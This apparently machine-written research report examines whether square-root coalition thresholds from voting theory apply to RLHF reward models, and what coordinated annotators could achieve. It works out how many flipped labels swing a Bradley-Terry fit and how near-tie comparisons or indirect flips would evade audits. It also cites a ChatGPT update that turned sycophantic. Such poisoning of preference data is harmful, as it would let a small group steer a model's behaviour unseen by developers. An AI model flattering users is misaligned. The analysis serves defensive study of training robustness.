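# Do square-root coalition thresholds apply to reward models trained on contested comparisons?

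## Coalitions, comparisons and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to fit a reward model, a function that scores any response to any prompt. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT's release, though it is now one of several stages in finishing a model.

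The fitting step resembles an election in that it combines many people's conflicting choices into a single set of scores. In large, close elections, the number of people who must coordinate to change the result grows only with the square root of the number of voters, to about a hundred among ten thousand or a thousand among a million. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) made this result more precise. If the same is true of reward models, a small organised group could settle how an AI system handles a disputed question, and the share of the data the group would need to supply would shrink as the developer collected more.

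### How developers collect comparisons

A comparison consists of one prompt and two responses. An annotator picks one of the responses, and the recorded choice is called a label.

Paid workers produce most of the labels used to train popular models. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, the two agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. Lambert describes a smaller contract as lasting six weeks and costing about $500,000. Ordinary users supply labels too. ChatGPT has shown people two responses side by side and asked which they prefer, and many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Companies sometimes train on these clicks and sometimes only use them to evaluate models. The two routes are very different for an organised group, because vendors screen their recruits while almost anyone can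 use a public chat product. Some labels now come from AI systems instead of people. Outsiders do not know what mix of sources the leading companies use, although Lambert reports that these companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Annotators often compare two responses on a scale. In Anthropic's early work, the scale had eight steps, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction, so each label becomes a binary choice, much like a vote in a two-candidate race.

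*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset from the chip company Nvidia. It holds 40,476 comparisons, each labelled by three to five of more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. For each comparison, the team kept the three labels that agreed best. They dropped the comparison if even those three lay too far apart, and otherwise averaged them. They left exact ties out of reward-model training. This cleaning tends to remove the label of a lone dissenter among five annotators, whether that person is careless, honest or part of a coalition (a group of annotators who coordinate their labels to move the trained model toward a shared aim). It also tends to remove contested comparisons, where honest annotators split close to evenly, and to leave consensus comparisons, where a large majority agree.

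*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within each country varied widely in the values they wanted a chatbot's answers to express. Language models mostly didn't offer that range. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a set of four sampled responses contained none that leaned toward traditional values, or none that leaned toward security and survival. Annotators can't express a disagreement about values when their options are nearly identical, so the team prompted a model to write deliberately diverse responses and collected 233,319 comparisons on them. Even in this dataset, only about 2,600 sets of responses have labels from ten or more people, while the square-root results are about large electorates.

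### From labels to scores

Nearly all reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The chance that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), matters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that A is preferred to B, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

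To fit the scores, developers minimise the logistic loss. Each label contributes

log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

A label adds 0.13 to the total over all labels if the chosen response already scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to minimize this total.

For a single comparison the answer comes out by hand. Suppose a annotators choose A and b choose B, and write g for the reward gap. The total loss is a·log(1 + exp(−g)) + b·log(1 + exp(g)). Setting its derivative to zero gives a predicted chance for A of exactly a / (a + b), and therefore

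g = log(a / b)

A 60–40 split in the labels gives a reward gap of 0.41, and an even split gives 0. The sign of the gap always matches the majority, so on one isolated comparison the reward model ranks the two responses as a majority vote would. With more than two responses, the idealised fit matches a voting rule called the Borda count. If every label favours the same response, the formula has no finite solution, but developers usually make only one pass over the data, which keeps the gap finite.

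In practice, a reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The same parameters produce the scores for every prompt, so a label on one question can shift scores on others. The comparisons cover a tiny part of the possible prompts and responses, and the model has to generalise to the rest. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, count this among the features that separate the problem from classical voting.

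### From scores to behaviour

Developers then adjust the language model to earn high reward while staying reasonably close to where it started. In the standard formulation they maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, and the penalty grows as the new distribution over responses moves away from the old one. Halpern and colleagues give the exact solution for the ideal case in which training reaches the optimum:

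new probability of y ∝ base probability of y × exp(β × r(y))

The base probability is how likely the model was to write response y before this stage. The constant β is the tilt strength. A larger β pushes the model harder toward high-reward responses and further from its starting behaviour.

For two responses, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(β × g). Suppose annotators again split 60–40 and the base model was equally likely to write either response. With β = 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the trained model reproduces the annotators' split. With β = 5, they become about 7.6 to 1, so between these two responses the model writes the majority's favourite about 88% of the time. Training can therefore turn a modest lead among annotators into near-uniform behaviour, which is a large part of why anyone would organise to gain such a lead.

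### The square root on a single comparison

Suppose n honest annotators label one comparison, each independently choosing A or B with equal probability. If a label for A counts as +1 and a label for B as −1, the sum is A's margin. Each label has mean 0 and variance 1. Because the labels are independent, their variances add, so the margin has variance n and standard deviation √n. With 10,000 annotators, the standard deviation is 100, and the margin will be between −100 and +100 about two-thirds of the time.

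Now a coalition adds k labels, all for A. Response A finishes ahead whenever the honest margin is above −k. The margin of many coin tosses closely follows a bell curve, so the chance of this is Φ(k / √n), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. With n = 10,000, ten added labels raise the chance from 50% to 54%, a hundred raise it to 84%, and two hundred to 98%. The coalition threshold, the size at which success changes from unlikely to likely, therefore grows like √n, although the chance rises smoothly rather than jumping at that point. The 84% overstates the coalition's effect a little, because A would have won half the time anyway. The hundred labels change the result only when B was leading by less than a hundred, which happens in about 34% of cases.

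| Honest labels | Added labels for an 84% chance | Added labels as a share of honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Adding a label for A moves the margin by 1. Flipping a label from B to A moves it by 2, because B loses one and A gains one. The effect of a coalition of existing annotators therefore depends on how its members would honestly have labeled. Suppose a hundred of the ten thousand annotators agree to label for A. If their honest views were evenly split, only about fifty change their labels, and the expected shift is 100, the same as from a hundred newcomers who label for A. If all hundred honestly preferred B, the shift is 200.

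The derivation depends heavily on the even split. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model on American and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of one vote deciding an election falls roughly as 1/n, not 1/√n, because large elections are close less often than the coin-toss model implies. One of their illustrations also applies to labels. Suppose the true share favouring A is uncertain, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the margin then has a standard deviation of about 1,000 instead of 100, and the coalition of one hundred raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 54%. If the honest annotators lean against the coalition by a fixed percentage, the deficit it must overcome grows in proportion to n.

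Honest labels may also behave differently from coin tosses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no settled view and produce one on the spot. They found that this inconsistency is systematic and biased in one direction, so it does not cancel out as the number of labels grows. Many majorities therefore depend on which annotators the developer counts. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

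It is also not obvious what n is. The relevant figure is the effective number of labels, meaning the amount of honest data that bears on one particular question, and it depends on how far the reward model generalises from one prompt to another. On a single comparison in Nvidia's dataset, n is three to five, and one or two coordinated labels could swing an even split if they survived the cleaning. If all 40,476 comparisons bore on the same question, the square root of n would be about 200.

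### Why the threshold matters

Public feedback already helps train widely used AI systems, and it can change them quickly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept this behaviour in check. The update had looked good in offline tests and in a trial with a small number of users.

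The episode doesn't test the square-root threshold, because nobody had organised those users and a thumbs-up rates one response instead of choosing between two. But it does show that these ratings can change a model's behaviour, so a group with an agenda could try to use them, and the company's usual checks missed the change the first time.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, under one published method for combining diverse preferences, even a single annotator who reports strategically can, in the worst case, reduce the result from nearly the best achievable to almost nothing. But worst cases can be very rare, and a developer deciding how many annotators to recruit, or how closely to watch them, needs to know what a coalition of a given size can usually do.

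There are three positions on whether square-root coalition thresholds apply to reward models. The first is that they do, because fitting scores to choices is similar enough to voting that about √n coordinated labels will change which responses a reward model scores higher. The second is that the square root holds only on contested comparisons, and that agreement among honest annotators raises the threshold. The third is that the threshold does not describe reward models at all, because they output continuous scores that generalise across prompts, and there is no single election for a coalition to win.

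## The case that reward fitting inherits the square-root threshold

The case for the first position combines theorems about elections with one about the Bradley-Terry fit. Under nearly every voting rule in common use, changing a close election with n voters takes a coalition of about √n. When every response has its own free score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses exactly as one of those rules, the Borda count, would. If each label counts as a ballot, the square-root threshold should also apply to reward models.

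### The square root in elections

The coin-toss calculation covered a choice between two options. In many elections, voters rank three or more. A scoring rule gives each option points for its position on each ballot and elects the option with the highest total. Under the Borda count with three options, first place is worth two points, second place one, and last place none.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed in 2007 that the threshold for most scoring rules is √n, where n is the number of voters, under a wide range of assumptions about how people vote. If a coalition grows more slowly than √n, its chance of changing the result approaches zero as the electorate grows. If it grows faster than √n but more slowly than n, its chance of being able to elect any candidate it likes approaches one.

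Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended this a year later to generalised scoring rules. Under these rules, each ballot adds a fixed list of numbers to a set of running totals, and the winner depends only on how the totals rank. Almost every familiar voting rule fits this description, including instant-runoff voting.

Both results left a gap at coalitions of about √n itself. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, filled it with simulations. He used three candidates and the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest vetoes wins. Vetoes carried random weights, and he ran 10,000 elections for each data point. When he plotted the coalition's success against its size divided by √n, the curves for different electorates fell on top of each other. A simple formula fitted them well:

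chance of electing the chosen candidate = 1 − (2/3) × exp(−k / √n)

Here k is the number of coalition members who vote after n others. With no coalition, the chosen candidate wins a third of the time. By this formula, a coalition of √n members raises that to about 75%, and one of 2√n to about 91%.

Mossel and colleagues then proved that the transition is smooth for every generalised scoring rule. They considered a coalition of size c√n and let n grow. For any positive c, the limiting chance that the coalition can change the result lies strictly between zero and one. It rises smoothly with c and has no jump anywhere. They made four assumptions:

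1. The number of candidates stays fixed as the electorate grows.
2. The rule treats all voters alike, so only the number of ballots of each kind matters.
3. Voters choose their rankings independently from the same distribution, and every possible ranking has at least some fixed probability δ.
4. Every candidate wins with at least some fixed probability ε, however large the electorate.

The fourth assumption implicitly limits the theorem to close elections. When voters choose independently from one distribution, the vote shares approach their expected values as n grows, so all the candidates can keep a real chance of winning only if those expected values are tied.

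The third assumption is less essential. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, allowed different voters to have different distributions. For many common rules, the Borda count among them, he found that the chance that some coalition of at most B voters can gain by misreporting is of order B/√n, until it levels off. Each extra member therefore adds a chance of order 1/√n. This estimate takes the worst case over the permitted distributions, though it also holds when voters simply pick rankings at random. (Other distributions can put the threshold elsewhere or leave the coalition with almost no chance at all.)

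Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, regards this uniformity as a drawback because an expression shared by so many rules can't help anyone choose between them. It is an advantage for the case about reward models because the argument doesn't require identifying the exact voting rule, as long as the fit resembles some ordinary one.

### Why treating voters alike is nearly enough

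A coalition of some multiple of √n voters is large enough under many rules besides scoring rules. Mossel and colleagues proved this half of the result for any rule that meets the four assumptions. Only one of those assumptions, that the rule treats voters alike, restricts how it counts votes. The proof has two steps.

The first step is to count, for each possible set of ballots, how many would have to change for a given candidate to win. Changing one ballot alters this count by at most one. If the n ballots are independent, McDiarmid's inequality then implies that the count rarely differs from its average by more than a few multiples of √n. But the count is zero whenever the candidate already wins, which happens with probability at least ε. Its average must therefore be at most a few multiples of √n, or a count of zero would be too rare. So in almost every election, changing a few multiples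 of √n ballots is enough to make the candidate win.

That step does not specify whose ballots must change, and the coalition controls only its own. The second step assumes that the rule treats voters alike, so if fifty people must switch from one ranking to another, any fifty with the first ranking will do. Every ranking has probability at least δ, so a coalition that is larger by a factor of roughly 1/δ will almost certainly contain enough members with each ranking to make all the changes itself.

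This argument establishes how fast the threshold grows, but very little else. Mossel and colleagues provide an explicit formula for the multiple of √n that suffices. For three candidates, random rankings and a 90% chance of success, the multiple is about 386. In an electorate of 10,000, the guarantee would therefore require a coalition of 38,600, which is larger than the electorate. Walsh's simulations, which used a different rule and a single chosen candidate, reached about the same chance of success with a coalition of 200. A developer who wants an actual number has to calculate it for their own case.

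The other half of the result, that a much smaller coalition will usually fail, requires further assumptions about the voting rule. Mossel and colleagues give an artificial counterexample, a rule that numbers the candidates, adds up the numbers of everyone's first choices, divides the total by the number of candidates and uses the remainder to pick the winner. This rule treats all voters alike, yet any single voter can always choose the result.

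Generalised scoring rules exclude such cases because of their geometry. Think of the shares of voters with each ranking as the coordinates of a point. A generalised scoring rule cuts the space of possible points into regions with a finite number of flat surfaces, and the winner is the same throughout each region. Xia writes out the Borda count for three candidates this way. Candidate 1's lead over candidate 2 is

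x₁₂₃ + 2x₁₃₂ − x₂₁₃ − 2x₂₃₁ + x₃₁₂ − x₃₂₁

where x₁₃₂ is the number of voters who rank candidate 1 first, 3 second and 2 last, and so on. The surface where this lead equals zero separates the points at which candidate 1 is ahead from those at which candidate 2 is. A coalition of c√n can change the result only if the honest votes land in a thin layer around such a surface. The honest votes form a bell-shaped cloud, and the probability inside a thin layer is at most proportional to its thickness, so it shrinks to zero along with c.

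### The Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda score

The second theorem connects this to reward models. It covers one prompt with a fixed set of responses, where the fit can adjust each response's score without affecting the others. A response's Borda score is its average share of wins against the other responses. In this setting, the fitted scores put the responses in the same order as their Borda scores.

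The proof is short. Suppose each pair of responses has N labels. Write W(y) for the total number of labels in which y wins, and σ(t) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). At the minimum of the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response y this condition reduces to

W(y) = N × Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)), summed over every other response z

The left side is the number of wins y had, and the right side is the number the fitted scores predict. The fit therefore matches every response's total wins exactly, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

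Now add N/2 to both sides. On the right, this is the same as including a comparison of y with itself, because σ(0) = 1/2. The condition becomes

W(y) + N/2 = N × F(r(y)), where F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)), summed over all responses z

The function F is now the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has more wins than another exactly when its fitted score is higher. Every response appears in the same number of labels, so total wins and Borda scores give the same order, which completes the proof.

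The proof assumes that the fit has a finite solution. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) guarantees one by adding a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds another increasing term to the right-hand side, so the order does not change.

Halpern and colleagues trace the result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, which contains the matching condition. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found the condition independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. The proof above does not use the Bradley-Terry assumption. This matters because a group of people who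 disagree about values will generally not fit that model, and a coalition would be trying to outweigh the labels of such a group.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a synthetic experiment. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, its value was either double the number or zero, depending on a coin toss whose result wasn't given to the fitted model. The average value keeps rising through 0.8, but the Borda score drops there from about 0.9 to about 0.45, because half the time these options lose to nearly everything. The learned scores closely followed the Borda score rather than the average value.

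### What a coalition gains from the Borda count

When reward fitting ranks options by Borda score, a coalition has a way to change the outcome that it lacks in a two-way vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue, but across the five rankings red has 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so standard reward fitting gives red the highest score.

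Suppose two of the three blue supporters now pretend to prefer green to red. Red drops to 5 wins, green rises to 4, and blue, still at 6, comes first. The blue supporters have reversed the order of red and blue by changing only their answers about red and green.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe comparisons as votes and conclude that annotators can have an incentive to misreport. Viewing reward fitting as a form of voting is now common. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats the loss function of a learned system as an implicit rule for combining preferences and lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem. The voting literature already has an estimate of how many manipulators it takes to change an outcome, so applying that estimate to reward fitting is natural.

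### Treating each label as a ballot

A label can be read as a ballot that gives one point to the chosen response and none to any other. Adding up these ballots gives each response's total wins. When every pair has the same number of labels, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by total wins, so its ranking is the result of a scoring rule applied to labels.

The election theorems assume that each voter ranks all the candidates, while a label covers only two. This difference is minor because the proofs require a fixed, finite number of kinds of ballot but don't rely on the ballots being rankings. With three responses, there are six possible rankings and six possible labels (A over B, B over A, and so on).

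For a small set of responses, the threshold can be calculated without the election theorems. Suppose annotators provide 10,000 labels comparing three responses, A, B and C, with about 3,333 labels for each pair. Honest annotators are evenly split between A and B, while 70% prefer A to C and 70% prefer B to C. The coalition wants A to score higher than B.

What decides this is A's total wins minus B's. On average the difference is zero, but it varies by chance:

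- Each label on A against B moves the difference by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The 3,333 labels contribute a variance of 3,333.
- Each label on A against C adds either 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. These labels contribute 700.
- The labels on B against C contribute another 700 in the same way.

The total variance is about 4,733, so the standard deviation is about 69. Flipping a label from B to A still moves the difference by 2, so about 34 flips shift it by one standard deviation and raise the chance that A outscores B from 50% to 84%.

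The coalition can also change the difference between A and B without flipping any labels that compare them directly. Flipping a label from C to A, or from B to C, moves the difference by 1. About 69 of these flips have the same effect as 34 direct ones. A developer who audits only the labels on A against B would miss them.

Thirty-four flips are 0.34% of the dataset. With a million labels, the standard deviation would be ten times larger and the coalition would need about 344 flips, or 0.034%. The threshold scales the same way on a single comparison.

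Adding responses while keeping the total number of labels fixed makes the coalition's task easier, because each response appears in fewer labels and there is less honest noise to overcome. When m responses share n labels evenly and annotators are split on every pair, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of √(n / (m − 1)). With ten responses and 10,000 labels, this is about 33, and 17 direct flips would give the coalition an 84% chance of success.

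These figures all count labels, but a coalition is made up of people. The average annotator in Nvidia's dataset supplied around 20 to 30 labels, so a few people could in principle supply 34 flips if they were assigned the right comparisons. But honest annotators also supply many labels each, and one person's labels on related questions tend to agree, which makes the noise from honest labels larger than the coin-toss figure. In the extreme case where everyone labels the same question equally often and never changes their mind, the square root applies to the number of people, not labels.

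### How far the proof reaches

In the example, the square-root threshold can be proved from the Borda theorem and the addition of variances, given a fixed set of responses, a free score for each, independent honest labels, an even split between A and B, and the same number of labels on every pair. Real datasets rarely satisfy the last condition.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the Borda theorem also holds when some responses come up more often than others, provided that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. The Borda score then becomes a weighted average in which wins against common responses count for more. The theorem no longer applies if the developer collects extra labels on particular pairs, such as those that seem hardest to judge.

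When some pairs are compared more often than others, total wins no longer determine the fitted ranking, and neither do average win shares. Suppose A and B split 100 labels evenly, A wins 70 of 100 against C, and B wins 7 of 10 against C. A has 120 wins and B has 57, yet the fit correctly gives them equal scores. Now suppose instead that A beats B in 9 of 10 labels, A wins 600 of 1,000 against C, and B wins 700 of 1,000 against C. A's average share of wins is 75% and B's is 40%, but the fit scores B about 0.4 higher because the 2,000 labels involving C outweigh the 10 direct ones. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that an earlier counterexample by Noothigattu and colleagues, which showed that reward fitting can contradict pairwise majorities, also relied on unequal numbers of comparisons.

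With uneven pairs, the fit is not a scoring rule, so the published theorems do not directly cover it. The square-root threshold very probably still holds, but the argument for this is original to this report, and none of the cited works proves it.

The argument relies on smoothness. As long as the comparisons link all the responses together, the logistic loss curves upwards in every direction that changes a reward gap. The fitted gap between A and B is therefore a smooth function of the share of wins recorded on each pair. Suppose the honest population's true shares would put this gap at exactly zero. Chance variation among n honest labels moves the recorded shares by about 1/√n, while k flips move them by about k/n. For changes this small, the gap responds almost in proportion, with an error of about 1/n. The flips begin to matter when k/n is comparable to 1/√n, which means when k is comparable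 to √n. The chance that A finishes ahead is then close to

Φ(a × k / √n)

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier and a is a constant that depends on how the labels are spread and which ones the coalition flips.

The surface on which A and B tie is now curved, but honest votes nearly always land within a few multiples of 1/√n of their expected position, and over that region a smooth surface departs from a flat one by only about 1/n. Mossel and colleagues' results also cover "almost" hyperplane rules, which may depart from flat surfaces by distances that shrink faster than 1/√n, as 1/n does. Their definition requires this closeness everywhere, so a full proof would also need to show that the distant regions are too improbable to matter.

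Uneven sampling therefore changes the constant but not the square-root scaling. In the earlier example, suppose the developer collects only 1,000 labels comparing A with B and 4,500 on each of the other two pairs. The standard deviation falls from 69 to about 54, and the coalition needs 27 direct flips instead of 34.

A harder problem for this position is that developers seldom collect many labels on the same few responses. Xiao and colleagues point out that each comparison usually has only one annotator, since a second would double the cost. They cite OpenAI's published procedure, in which an annotator ranked 4 to 9 responses to a prompt, producing 6 to 36 comparisons. If each prompt is treated as an election, it has a single voter. If response A wins five of its comparisons and response B wins four but loses to A, flipping the label between them puts B ahead, so the threshold is one label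 rather than the square root of a large number of voters.

Getting a large n requires pooling labels from many prompts, which a reward model can do only through parameters that the prompts share. The half of the election result that needs only equal treatment of voters gives no useful guarantee here, even though the fitting procedure doesn't normally consider who supplied a label. The coalition size it requires grows with 1/δ, and δ is at most one divided by the number of kinds of ballot. A dataset with 40,000 different comparisons has 80,000 possible kinds of label, so the required coalition would be larger than the dataset.

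## The case that contested comparisons are where organised groups have most influence

Every square-root figure so far depends on honest annotators favouring neither response on average. According to the second position, those figures are correct, but in most comparisons honest annotators do favour one response on average, so an organised group should expect to have most of its influence on the contested ones.

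### What a settled majority costs a coalition

Suppose n honest annotators label one comparison, and each prefers A with probability p, where p is above one half. On average np of them choose A and n(1 − p) choose B, so A's expected lead is

np − n(1 − p) = n × (2p − 1)

A coalition that wants B to win must add about this many labels. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, works through this case before proving a much more general theorem. The honest margin still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 2√(np(1 − p)), which is never more than √n. For any fixed p above one half, the lead becomes much larger than this as n grows.

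With 10,000 honest labels, the lead is 1,000 at 55% and 4,000 at 70%. To have an 84% chance of winning, the coalition must add one standard deviation on top:

| Honest share preferring A | Added labels, n = 10,000 | Added labels, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 50.5% | 200 (2%) | 11,000 (1.1%) |
| 55% | 1,100 (11%) | 101,000 (10.1%) |
| 70% | 4,100 (41%) | 401,000 (40.1%) |
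| 90% | 8,100 (81%) | 801,000 (80.1%) |

When at least 55% of honest annotators prefer A, having 100 times as much data barely changes the share a coalition needs. When they are exactly tied, the same increase cuts that share to a tenth of its previous value. If the coalition consists of existing annotators who would honestly have chosen A, rather than new ones, flipping about 500 labels cancels the lead at 55%, and flipping about 2,000 cancels it at 70%. This is half the number of labels that new annotators would have to add, but it grows with the amount of data at the same rate.

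A settled majority also makes the outcome much more predictable. At 55%, a coalition that adds 800 labels has about a 2% chance of winning, and one that adds 1,200 has about a 98% chance. A coalition of 100, which wins 84% of the time on a tie, has less than one chance in a billion billion. (It would still narrow the reward gap slightly, which may count as success of another kind.)

Mossel and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem, noting that they would take a coalition proportional to n.

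### How close to even a comparison has to be

The square root governs as long as A's expected lead is no bigger than the chance variation. Setting n(2p − 1) equal to √n gives

p = 1/2 + 1/(2√n)

With 100 labels this is 55%, so honest opinion has to be within five percentage points of even. With 10,000 labels it has to be within about half a point, and with a million labels, within a twentieth of a point. As the dataset grows, a smaller share of the labels can swing a true tie, but most of the comparisons that would have counted as ties in a smaller dataset are no longer close enough to even.

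How many comparisons lie in such a narrow band depends on how opinion is spread. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* studies coalitions under the Impartial Anonymous Culture assumption. With two options, this makes every possible tally equally likely, from unanimity for one side to unanimity for the other. A coalition that adds k labels then reverses the result of a single comparison with probability of about k/(2n). For 100 labels among 10,000, that is 0.5%, compared with 34% under the coin-toss model.

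Developers have the labels and can check how they split, so an old defence of the coin-toss model gives them little reason to use it, whatever the defence's merits for designing a constitution. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) sets out this defence in discussing how to weight the votes of EU member states. The model measures what voters are free to do rather than what they actually do, and it is the best available when there is no data on actual voting.

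But an organised group would target near ties rather than pick comparisons at random, and the averages above don't measure how well it would do on those. Near ties are hard to find. The band extends 1/(2√n) on either side of even, which is one standard error of a share estimated from n labels, so a coalition would need to see about as many honest labels as the developer has to tell whether a comparison lay inside it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two AI models. Telling nearly level models apart there takes thousands of judgments.

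A coalition can do reasonably well without that precision. Suppose it picks topics known to divide people, on which the honest share for A averages 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 8% of its targets would fall within half a point of even. It would still waste most of its effort, but far less than if it had chosen at random.

Comparisons between closely matched models also help a coalition a little, because users call more of them ties. On Chatbot Arena, users call a tie in 11.4% of judgments for the median pair of models, but in 21.1% for the median closely matched pair. If a developer discards ties, 10,000 judgments at the higher rate leave about 7,900 usable labels, and the square root of the number of labels drops from 100 to 89. The coalition would lose none of its labels, because its members would never call a tie.

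### Xia's four cases

The two-response calculation generalises to nearly every common voting rule. Xia fixes the number of candidates, draws n votes independently from one distribution and asks how many votes a coalition must add or change to get the result it wants. As n grows, the answer almost always falls into one of four categories:

- none, because the coalition already has its result
- a number of order √n
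- a number of order n
- no number is enough

The number of votes a coalition needs grows as √n or as n, never at an intermediate rate such as n^0.75. Two running totals with the same average differ by about √n through chance alone, while two with different averages differ by an amount proportional to n. A coalition therefore needs about √n votes if it can succeed by reordering only totals with the same average, but a fixed share of all votes if it must reorder even one pair with different averages.

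In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia turns the question round and fixes the coalition's size, here written k (Xia's symbol is B). The coalition's highest chance of success then depends on where the permitted distributions allow average honest opinion to lie. For a coalition that wants to turn a win for A into a win for B, the cases are:

| Where average honest opinion can lie | Chance that a coalition of size k succeeds |
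|---|---|
| Irrelevant, because no tally exists from which k members could make the change | Zero |
| Only where no coalition of any size could make the change | Exponentially small in n |
| On the tie between A and B | Rises with k and levels off when k is of order √n |
| Never on the tie, but within reach of a large enough coalition | Exponentially small until k reaches a certain share of n, then levels off at its maximum |

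The second row covers comparisons where honest annotators already prefer B by a fixed percentage. Only a fluke would put A ahead there, so A almost never has a win to overturn. The 55% and 70% examples belong in the fourth row. Only the third row contains a square root, and that row applies exactly when the comparison is contested.

Within the third row, the chance for the Borda count and many other rules is of order

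min(k / √n, 1)

A coalition of size k can change the result when the honest tally is within about k votes of a tie. Honest tallies spread over a range of about √n. Once k reaches about √n, extra members can't raise the order of magnitude of the coalition's influence, which is why that influence is capped at 1.

When a coalition needs several near ties at once, its chance of success includes a factor of k/√n for each one. Xia shows this for a coalition trying to make the last-placed of m candidates win. Under scoring rules other than veto, its chance is of order (k/√n) raised to the power m − 1, because all m totals have to be close together. With four responses and a coalition a tenth the size of √n, the chance is about one in a thousand, compared with about one in ten for overturning a simple tie. A small group trying to promote an unpopular response therefore needs all the responses to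 be nearly tied.

The condition concerns average opinion, so a comparison can be contested even if no individual annotator is in two minds. Suppose 5,000 annotators each choose A with probability 90% and another 5,000 each choose it with probability 10%. The average is an even split. The honest margin varies less than it would with 10,000 undecided people, because most of these annotators are predictable, and its standard deviation is 60 instead of 100. Two firm camps of equal size are thus easier to tip than a crowd of the undecided. (If the developer draws annotators at random from the two camps, the number from each camp also varies, and the figure goes back to 100.)

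Xia also considers an adversary who alters a fixed share of the honest votes in the worst possible way before the coalition acts. The near-tie band then stops shrinking as n grows. With 1% of labels altered, even a small coalition can have a substantial chance of succeeding wherever the honest share is below about 51%, at any n. Systematic errors in honest labels could have some of the same effect if they favoured the coalition.

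### What changes when developers train on majority labels

Some developers collect several labels on each comparison and reduce them to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice, and Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do it and treat the minority's labels as noise. The reward model is then fitted to the same label whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0.

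With only two responses, using majority labels doesn't change which one scores higher, because the ordinary fit already follows the majority. With three or more, it changes the voting rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to one majority label per pair ranks responses by the Copeland rule. Under this rule, a response's score is the number of other responses it beats in a majority contest. As in the argument for the Borda count, the fit matches every response's total wins, but a win now means a majority win. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that Copeland ignores the size of each victory.

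This matters a good deal for the second position, because under the Borda count agreement protects less against a coalition than it appears to. In the earlier example with three responses, flipping 69 comparisons with C gave the coalition an 84% chance of putting A ahead of B, without having to overturn the clear 70–30 majority on those comparisons.

If the developer first reduces each pair's 3,333 labels to one majority label, those 69 flips achieve nothing, because reversing a 70–30 majority takes about 667. The outcome then depends on the labels comparing A with B, where the coalition needs 29 flips for its 84% chance, slightly fewer than the 34 it needed before. Majority labels therefore make the consensus pairs far harder to attack and the contested pair a little easier, as the second position predicts.

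Most real panels are tiny by comparison. With five annotators, one person decides the majority label whenever the other four split two against two, and this happens with probability

6 × p² × (1 − p)²

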